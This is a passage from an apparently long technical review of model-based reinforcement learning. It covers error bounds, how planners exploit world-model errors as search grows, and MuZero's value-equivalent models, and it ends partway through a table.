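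Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause. The older proof lets the model misplace a further share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track how much the predicted and real distributions over states still overlap, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. Writing $h$ for the effective horizon, and assuming the rewards are correct, the largest possible error in any policy's value is

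$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

In the example above, this is about 83. Two models can disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction only if their errors on the two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so this can't happen if $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon. The dead-end example reaches the limit exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions.

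With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, trusting the learned model's ranking at the safe horizon could lead to a real loss of up to $2\varepsilon$. The model might rank one policy slightly above another that is really much better, and the definition ignores such a pair because the model's margin is small.

A short horizon has its own cost, because the agent ignores everything that happens later. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the horizon $h$ that the planner uses from the horizon $h_{\text{eval}}$ that really matters. If the agent estimates its transition model from $n$ samples of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from planning is with high probability at most

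$$(h_{\text{eval}}-h)+2h^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of policies in play})}{2n}}$$

with some constants left out of the logarithm. The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it falls as the planner looks further ahead. The right-hand term is the cost of an inaccurate model, which rises with the horizon and falls with more data. A policy is "in play" if it would be optimal under some transition model. If only immediate reward counts, this normally leaves one policy, but with a long enough horizon nearly every policy qualifies. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe planning too far ahead as overfitting, since the planner has more policies to choose from than the data can distinguish.

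Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but with 5 to 50 short sequences of data, the best discount factor for planning averaged below about 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best value rose with more data. Random problems probably exaggerate the effect, because their states mix quickly and early choices have few lasting consequences. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a tree search an accurate simulator and varied its budget of simulated sequences. The best search depth increased as the budget grew from 5,000 to 100,000 sequences.

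### Will a planner find the reversed pairs?

The exploitability theorem strongly supports premise 1, that every learned model is wrong somewhere. It shows that if the model's errors change the ranking of policies at all, they must reverse the order of at least one pair. It gives much less support to premises 2 and 3, because it doesn't show that a planner will choose the worse policy of such a pair, or that this policy would perform much worse than the other.

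The gradient argument uses very small steps, so the two policies it produces may be almost equally good. If both are within 0.01 of the best real value, picking the wrong one lowers the real value by at most 0.01. The result for near-optimal policies is more worrying when the policies are near-optimal in the learned model, because a planner heads for those policies and their real values may be much lower. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability also counts good policies that get low scores, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to actual hacking.

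*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If we take random choice as the base policy for the two evaluators in the previous section, optimising against the noisy one would not count as reward hacking, but optimising against the mostly exact one would once the search is large enough to do worse than chance.

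The search budget doesn't appear in the theorem or in the safe horizon, and the simulation lemma limits the harm that even unlimited search can do. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the learned model has a real value at most $2B$ below the best possible. This is because the model underestimates the truly best policy by at most $B$, rates its own best policy at least as high, and overestimates that policy by at most $B$. With a model error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11 steps, a perfect search loses at most 2 points out of a possible 11. A planner that stops early has a weaker guarantee, because it may also fall short of the model's best policy. More search can still make the real result worse, but only within these limits.

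The guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, which is hard for a learned model to achieve. A model that is completely wrong about one action in one state has $\delta=1$, which shortens the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 to two steps. Such errors can occur wherever the training data has a gap, and a planner can find them, as the plan that went through the wall in Tian and colleagues' experiment shows.

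The formula's error measure also suits many current world models badly. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that total variation, the measure behind $\delta$, equals 1 whenever the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, however close together they are. A model that predicts a single position for a robot arm and misses by a millimetre therefore counts as completely wrong. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions and an agent that can see the full state, whereas a robot with a camera moves through a continuous world and sees only part of it.

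Asadi and colleagues instead measure how far the predicted outcomes are from the real ones. If each prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, the error after $n$ steps is at most $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. One step can multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most some factor in the model and some factor in the real world, and $K$ is the smaller of the two. If $\Delta$ is one millimetre, the limit after ten steps is 2 millimetres for $K=0.5$, 10 for $K=1$ and 113 for $K=1.5$. The guarantee is therefore useful for smooth motion but weak near the edge of a doorway, where a tiny difference in position can determine whether the robot gets through.

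Other versions of the lemma replace the worst error with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that a policy visits inside the learned model, so the planner's choice of policy affects which errors count. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds the value error of all policies at once using the average error on the training data. The bound requires values to change smoothly and includes a factor for how well the data covers what the policies might do, so it gives little assurance about a policy that goes where there is little data.

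Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, measured how often a learned model ranks policies in the wrong order. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a walker, and compared the model's ranking over 500 steps with the simulator's. The rank correlations were 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, meaning that the model ordered roughly 98% and 90% of pairs correctly. They then drew random pools of policies and picked the one the model scored highest in each. When the pool grew from 8 policies to 32, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best in the pool shrank for the cheetah, where it was already tiny, but rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale for the walker.

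They also took ten policies for each robot and optimised them further against the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. The original policies' returns had ranged from 40 to 116 for the cheetah and from 24 to 171 for the walker. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so although the drop looks like model exploitation, much of it may have come from optimisation that failed even in the model.

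## Do current planners make worse plans when they search longer?

Researchers can test premise 3 by letting a planner search for longer in a fixed world model and executing the plans it returns. In an early study, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compared different planners instead. Their paper, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, describes planning as an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model, and argues that a more efficient planner is more likely to exploit the model's errors in this way. They trained a model of a simulated chemical reactor on data from its usual controllers. A gradient-based planner then chose settings for three valves that should have raised output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the model's predictions, and the pressure went over its limit.

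On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the gradient-based planner also exploited the model easily, while the cross-entropy method exploited it less. Neither planner exploited the model on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. Tian and colleagues point out that Boney's team also showed one case in which the true return fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high. In November 2026, Tian's team set out to measure how common this is.

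### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues used three world models released by other researchers. DINO-WM predicts the features that a general-purpose image network extracts from each frame. JEPA-WM uses the same image network with a different predictor, and LeWM is the small model built by Maes and colleagues. The planners were the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages its sampled plans and gives more weight to those with better scores. The researchers executed the plan from every round, not just the final one, starting from the same state each time. This showed when a planner found a working plan and whether later rounds kept it.

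In the Wall task, an agent must go through the only door in a wall to reach a goal on the other side. With DINO-WM as the world model and CEM as the planner, success across 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds (the released setting) and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout, but the true distance, measured the same way from the frame the simulator reached, began to rise after round 11.

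The decline was much smaller with LeWM. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

To see why the plans got worse, the researchers executed 50 of the planner's candidate plans on Wall. At round 10, a difference in predicted cost between two candidates corresponded to a true difference about 85% as large, on average. At round 20, the figure was only 44%. By then, most of the predicted difference came from the model's errors, so the planner was choosing candidates mainly by those errors.

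Tian and colleagues summarise the damage with an adversarial rate. This is the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan from at least one round solves. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner.

| Task | Planner | World model | Solved problems that the final plan fails | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
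| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Push-T | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| Push-T | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
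| Push-T | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three models.

The adversarial rate can exaggerate the harm done by long searches. A borderline plan may work after one round and fail after the next, and 30 executions give it many chances to work once. On Cube with CEM, the final plan failed 25 of the 152 problems that some round had solved. But the best single round solved only about 136 problems and the final round solved 127, so stopping every search at the best round would have solved about nine more problems, not 25. On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the loss measured this way is still large, at about 25 problems instead of 64.

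### Why the model's own scores miss the bad plans

An obvious remedy is to flag suspicious plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, comparing later plans that still worked with later plans that failed. They evaluated each warning score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

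The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored slightly below chance on both tasks. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

These scores fail because the planner keeps only plans whose predicted future ends at the goal. The goal is an ordinary state, so the predicted final state looks ordinary whether or not the prediction is correct. In all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

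The actions themselves are slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data reached an AUROC of 0.63. Limiting every action to that range raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, so limiting single actions cannot rule them out.

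### A labelling error behind the worst case

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the video frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rules, so it predicted half the actual change in position for each action. Its validation loss looked normal. The planner exploited the error by choosing actions that were too large.

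Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. In a check on 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 84% with corrected labels but only 42% with the original ones, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the extra training.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports the same mismatch in the Wall data used to test JEPA-WM. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall. One faulty data set may therefore account for much of the evidence that long searches do serious damage, but it can't account for the losses on Cube and Reacher.

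### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues also built a repair, the round-trip check, that needs no corrected data. It uses a second small network to infer which actions would take the agent from one state to the next. The actions recovered from the model's predicted states should match the planned ones if the predictions are correct, but they may differ if the model wrongly predicts that the planned actions lead to the goal.

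The world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. For example, stepping left and then up leads to the same place as stepping up and then left. The network therefore predicts only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it predicted this sum almost perfectly, whereas a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average.

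If $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$ and $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch between planned and recovered sums, the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,r(a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The planner will prefer a working plan to an adversarial one if

$$\lambda\,[\,r(a_{\text{adv}})-r(a_{\text{work}})\,]>\hat c(a_{\text{work}})-\hat c(a_{\text{adv}})$$

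The adversarial plan's mismatch only has to exceed the better plan's by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference, so the check can improve the search even if it can't identify every bad plan.

On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the check raised success from 39% to 76%. Stopping at the best round raised it to 56%, and penalising plans on which an ensemble of five predictors disagreed raised it to 61%. On Cube, the check raised success from 64% to 79%. The largest absolute gain was on Wall with JEPA-WM and MPPI, from 56% to 94%. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1%.

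The check does not always help. It brought no significant gain for the planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success fell from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T, where a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. On Reacher, where actions turn the joints of an arm and do not simply add up, it raised success only from 37% to 41%. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%. Once the check is part of the score, the planner optimises for it too and may find plans that exploit errors in both networks.

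### A larger search that helped

Zhang and Li's main experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. They compared a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 candidates each, to the released setting of 30 rounds of 300. The models were JEPA-WM and a version of DINO-WM that JEPA-WM's developers had trained for comparison. Each condition used the same 144 episodes per task. In some runs the agent executed one plan to the end, and in others it replanned after every block of five actions.

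| World model | Task | One plan, small search | One plan, released search | Replanning, small search | Replanning, released search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM | PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 56.9% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 16.7% | 61.8% | 41.0% | 68.8% |
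| DINO-WM | Wall | 16.0% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 72.9% |

The larger search raised single-plan success in every row, most of all on Push-T with JEPA-WM, from 12.5% to 67.4%.

Zhang and Li also executed every candidate from the last round of each search. After the small search on Push-T with JEPA-WM, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 18.1% of episodes, and one picked at random from the last round succeeded in 1.8%. After the released search, both succeeded in 66.7%. The other rows showed the same pattern, with the two rates within three percentage points of each other after the released search.

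One reason is that the earlier rounds have used most of the information in the score. By round 30 the planner has discarded the worst regions, and the finalists resemble one another. But in 14 to 86 of the 144 episodes, depending on the model and task, some finalists succeeded and others failed. Even in these episodes, the top-scored candidate was at most 6 percentage points more likely to succeed than a random one.

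Zhang and Li tested whether the poor choices came from the predictions or the distance measure by rescoring the small search's finalists on the frames each one actually reached. They measured how far the top-scored candidate fell short of the best one, as a share of the shortfall from picking at random. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, using real outcomes cut this share from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the problem lay in the predictions. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so choosing among the finalists by distance would have worked poorly even with perfect predictions.

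### Why the two results are compatible

The two teams got similar results when they ran nearly the same test. With JEPA-WM, one plan and the released CEM settings, Tian and colleagues measured 67% success on Push-T and 71% on Wall, while Zhang and Li measured 67.4% and 73.6%.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how small the initial search is. A search that scores 320 candidates often finds no working plan, so scoring 9,000 can help a lot. Comparing two budgets also doesn't show whether the search solved some problems and then lost them in between. On Wall with JEPA-WM, success rose from 27.1% to 73.6% between Zhang and Li's two budgets, but Tian and colleagues found that the full search ended up failing 14% of the problems it had solved along the way.

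Adding candidates to each round may also affect success differently from adding rounds. With the original DINO-WM on Wall, tripling the candidates raised success from 39% to 45%, while doubling the rounds lowered it to 28%. On Cube, tripling the candidates lowered success from 64% to 59%, so adding candidates is not reliably safer.

The choice of model matters too. Zhang and Li's retrained DINO-WM solved 64.6% of Wall episodes with the released search and one plan, while the version that Tian and colleagues tested solved 39%. Zhang and Li saw the largest gain on Push-T, where Tian and colleagues found few lost problems with any model.

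*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) offers a way to predict whether more search will help. It takes tasks with a known solution and compares that solution's predicted cost with the predicted costs of the candidates CEM tried. If the known solution has the lowest predicted cost, the planner would have chosen it but never found it, which is a search failure. If a failing candidate has an equal or lower predicted cost, the model has ranked the two wrongly, which is a scoring failure.

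On Push-T, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 were scoring failures. The distance measure was not at fault there. It separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the frames that the simulator reached, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions.

As expected, quadrupling the candidates in each round led the planner to solve more Push-T problems with DINO-WM (70 of 96, up from 62) but not more Metaworld problems. The larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 Metaworld problems, but the number solved went from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, the number of Metaworld problems solved rose from 27 to 34, which fits the expectation less well but could be chance.

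In another experiment, Jia and colleagues degraded the model by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor less precisely, without changing the task or planner. The share of Push-T failures that were scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that the size of the model's errors, not just the type of task, determines which kind of failure is most common.

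Jia and colleagues got a different result on Wall than Tian and colleagues did. They classed 19 of 25 failures as search failures, whereas in Tian's experiment the planner had found and then abandoned a working plan in 64 of the 90 problems it failed. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different versions of DINO-WM, since CEM solved 61% of Wall problems in Jia's study, close to Zhang and Li's figure for the retrained version.

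Two other papers describe planners limited by search. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) reports that a planner that first chooses subgoals and then the actions to reach them succeeds more often with more CEM samples. *IMWM* (2026) finds that with exact dynamics, if the planner has sampled a successful candidate, the score nearly always ranks one first.

### What replanning repairs and hides

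Most benchmarks let the agent replan, so it can sometimes recover from a bad plan. On Wall, the released procedure for DINO-WM also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the first plan solved 54% of the problems under this procedure, and a second plan raised the total to 88%. A reader who saw only the 88% could not tell that 20 more rounds of search would reduce single-plan success to 39%.

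On Wall, the agent reached 89% success with the round-trip check, so replanning had made the check almost unnecessary. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

Replanning can also hide how poorly a score ranks candidate plans. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, success with replanning was about 90% at both search budgets Zhang and Li tested. With the smaller budget, the last round of search contained a successful candidate in 90.3% of episodes, but a successful candidate ranked first in only 56.2%. The agent succeeded anyway because it could correct its course five more times.

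An agent that replans also searches more in total, so part of the benefit of replanning may come from the extra search rather than from new observations. Zhang and Li separated the two effects on Push-T by choosing a single plan from 1,920 candidates, the same total that replanning used in an episode. The single plan succeeded in 48.6% of episodes and replanning in 36.1%. On PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 candidates did better than a single plan chosen from 9,000, so the new observations did help there.

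In some systems, replanning makes exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues' agent started each search from the plan it had found at the previous step. This saves computation, but the planner keeps optimising the same plan, so errors can accumulate as they would in one very long search.

Replanning helps much less when the goal is far beyond the planner's horizon. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead on robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Replanning raised success from 23% to 30%. Looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert raised it to 76%.

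All of these agents work in simulators where a failed attempt usually wastes only time. An agent can recover from a wrong turn in a maze by replanning, but replanning can't undo an action that breaks something.

### How much search is enough?

If long searches are often useless or harmful, developers should be able to shorten them without lowering success much. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues tried this in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* on 16 combinations of model and task, all with replanning. For the CEM planners, they started with one round of 300 candidates and added rounds until they were 95% confident that success was no more than two percentage points below that of the full 9,000-candidate search. They then compared the chosen search length with the full one on new episodes.

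The chosen budgets averaged 30% of the full budget and ranged from 3.3% to 80%. Success on the new episodes was higher with the smaller budget in eight combinations, equal in four and lower in four. The largest drop was six points, on Push-T.

On Cube, all five models scored two to five points higher with less search. Each difference is small for a test of 100 episodes, but the direction was the same for all five and matches the decline that Tian and colleagues found on Cube. Extra search most clearly hurt INTACT on Reacher. INTACT starts its search from a learned guess at good actions, and it succeeded in every test episode with one round of search but in only 85% with 30 rounds. Later rounds may have moved the planner away from a good starting guess.

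LeWM needed 80% of the full search budget on Reacher, which is surprising because Tian and colleagues measured an adversarial rate of 47% for the same model and task. If longer searches steadily made its plans worse, a much shorter search should have done at least as well. Some of that 47% may come from plans on the border between success and failure, although replanning could also be hiding a real decline.

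Extra rounds can also change a plan without making it better or worse. INTACT solved 96% of development episodes on Push-T with either 8 or 30 rounds, but the first block of actions differed between the two in all 100 episodes.

More search can't help much if the planner scores its plans against the wrong target. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) tested LeWM on goals 100 to 150 actions away, with a planner that looked five actions ahead and then replanned. When the planner scored plans by their distance to the final goal, it succeeded in 9.2% of episodes on average, even with 30 rounds of search. When it used a nearby point on a similar recorded route as the target, it succeeded in 59.8%. Two rounds of search towards the nearby point beat 30 rounds towards the final goal on all four tasks.

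An agent often has to move away from a goal before it can reach it, for instance to go round an obstacle. A planner that scores only the distance after a few steps will reject the detour. Liu and colleagues prove that such a planner can leave the agent standing still forever, even if its predictions are perfect and its search always finds the best-scoring plan. Alrasheed and colleagues likewise saw success drop for distant targets when they replaced the world model with the real simulator. These failures come from how the planner scores plans, so improving the model's predictions would not fix them.

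*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) identifies another fault of this kind. A planner may look ten steps ahead but execute only the first five before replanning. If it scores only the predicted state at step ten, it scores a state that the agent never reaches under that plan. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed the problem on Push-T and TwoRoom. On a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best score based on latent states reached 26.5%, while planning through waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. In such cases the scoring rule causes a failure that an observer might blame on the world model.

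### What this means for premise 3

Premise 3 is that stronger planning finds more plans whose scores are too high. The experiments support a modest version of this when "stronger" means only a larger search budget. Longer searches reliably lower the predicted cost, but past a certain point the real outcome stops improving. The planner is then choosing plans that are more overrated, though not necessarily worse.

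Longer search makes the executed plans worse in some current systems but not in others. On Push-T, extra search keeps helping by smaller and smaller amounts, much as it did with the noisy evaluator described earlier. The original DINO-WM on Wall behaves more like the mostly exact evaluator, because a single systematic flaw that barely affected the average error determined the outcome once the search was long enough. Outside Wall, most of the measured declines in overall success were a few percentage points, and the main exception was INTACT on Reacher.

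Search budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether plans will get worse. The size of the model's errors relative to the real differences between the remaining plans matters more. As a search narrows, the remaining plans become more alike but the errors persist, so the errors become larger relative to those differences. This would also happen at budgets far beyond those tested here. Tian and colleagues tested at most 27,000 candidates per plan.

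## Does MuZero's kind of model resist the problem or worsen it?

The latent world models tested above predict an image, or features of one, and the planner measures how close the prediction comes to a goal. MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and good actions, because its planner uses nothing else. This might make it harder to exploit, since its training concentrates on the numbers that the planner compares. It might also make exploitation worse, since the model can get those numbers right for familiar behaviour without learning anything that carries over to unfamiliar behaviour. In the experiments so far, the model itself gives little protection, and most of MuZero's protection seems to come from the policy prior that steers its search.

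### How MuZero learns and plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's model, which consists of three networks. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs an immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. The prediction network takes any hidden state and outputs a policy $p^k$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v^k$, which estimates future reward. To simulate a sequence of moves, MuZero encodes the recent observations once and then applies the dynamics network once per move.

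In training, the model starts from a recorded situation and runs forward five steps, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step, the training process compares three predictions with their targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward that the agent received.
- The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the reward collected over the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows.
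- The target for the policy is the share of its passes that the tree search gave to each action at that point in the game.

The loss adds up the errors, apart from a further term that penalises large network weights:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\right]$$

Here $u$, $z$ and $\pi$ are the targets for reward, value and policy. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transition from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own. The hidden states can take any form that makes the three predictions accurate.

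The policy target comes from the search, which usually finds better actions than the policy network suggests. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

MuZero's developers call each pass down the search tree a simulation. At every state $s$ on the way down, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

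$Q(s,a)$ is the average predicted return of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior, the probability the prediction network assigns to the action. $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have taken the action, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions in that state. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with $N(s)$.

The prior strongly affects how soon the search first tries an action. Suppose the favoured action has a rescaled value of 1 and an untried action starts at 0. By this formula, the search first tries an action with a prior of 1% after about 5,000 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.1% after about 100,000. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, so it would not have tried either action in this situation.

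MuZero even relies on the prior to keep its search within the rules. It rules out illegal moves only in the current position, where the game supplies the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree, illegal moves are not ruled out, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

### When is it enough to predict values correctly?

A model is value-equivalent if the calculations used in planning give the same results in the model as in the real world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this using the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of how good each state is by looking one step ahead:

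$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=E\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

Here $v$ is any function that gives each state a number, $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if its updates match the real ones for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions rules out more models. Only a perfect model qualifies if the sets include every function and, for each state and action, a policy that takes that action in that state.

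Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, propose a looser requirement. The model must give each policy in the set its true value in every state:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s)=v_\pi(s)$$

Many imperfect models meet this requirement even when the set contains all policies. In a small four-room grid world, the researchers trained a model in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors canceled out, so every policy still had its correct value.

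They also prove that if such a model gives the correct value to every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, so even unlimited search would do no harm. The model may still give wrong values to policies that choose actions at random, so it could count as exploitable under the theorem discussed earlier even though it is safe for a perfect planner.

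The guarantee fails if the set leaves out even one deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues consider the case where the missing policy is the best one and the model underrates it. The model can also overrate a bad policy that the set leaves out. Suppose an agent always takes the left of two doors and earns 1 point. A model that predicts 1 point for the left door and 5 for the right is value-equivalent for the agent's own policy, whatever is behind the right door. If the right door actually gives no points, a planner that uses this model will still choose it.

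Checking a model against every deterministic policy is impractical in any realistic task, since even ten states and four actions allow more than a million policies. Grimm and colleagues show that for a simplified version of MuZero, and under a smoothness assumption, the training loss limits the model's error for just one policy, the agent's current one. They also stored past policies and trained the model on their values, which slightly improved the median Atari score. But past policies are usually worse than the current one, and a planner looks for better ones, so this training doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate for the policies where planning most depends on its accuracy.

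### Does more search make MuZero stronger?

At least in Go, MuZero played much better when it searched up to about a hundred times longer than in training, even though its learned model had no explicit knowledge of the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches that took about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with up to 10 seconds. Its strength kept rising with search time, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searches using the exact rules.

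In Atari, MuZero's average score rose until about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training. With much longer searches, it stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network without any search.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured where the benefit of search comes from in eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three control tasks with simulated bodies. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, an agent that searched during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3%. An agent that looked only one step ahead reached 46.7%. Most of the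 benefit therefore came from using search during training, where it supplied better targets and more useful experience. Search after training also mattered a lot in Go and in Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum.

The researchers varied the number of simulations for trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go. Full MuZero beat the same agents without search by 7.4 percentage points. At 625 simulations, at least 12 times the usual number, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual search. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly with more search, while scores on Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, got worse.

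These declines are small, and errors in the dynamics network don't fully explain why longer searches helped so little. When Hamrick and colleagues let the search use the real simulator, running 25 to 625 simulations raised scores by only about 2 points over the usual agent. The policy network may already have been close to the best policy in these tasks, leaving search little to improve.

### How accurate are the model's values?

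In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the simulator gave for the same sequence.

For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with longer ones. The longest horizons tested were those used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

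The model made larger errors when predicting the results of unfamiliar behaviour. For each task, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of actions (eight actions long in Cart Pole, four in the other two tasks) by how likely the agent was to choose it. Predictions were worse for less likely sequences in all three tasks and throughout training. The pattern seemed to grow stronger as training went on, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

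Some unfamiliar behaviour is bad, and a sensible planner might never consider it. The researchers therefore also tested how well a model from early in training could evaluate policies the same agent learned later. Its errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a planner using it would have had trouble recognising a better policy even if the search had found one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where a test of only five steps may have been too short to reveal much difference between policies.

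He and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning by running the tree search with and without the policy prior. In the version without it, which they call free search, every action had the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model's predictions and not on the value network's estimates.

| Task | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the prior in the learned model |
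|---|---|---|
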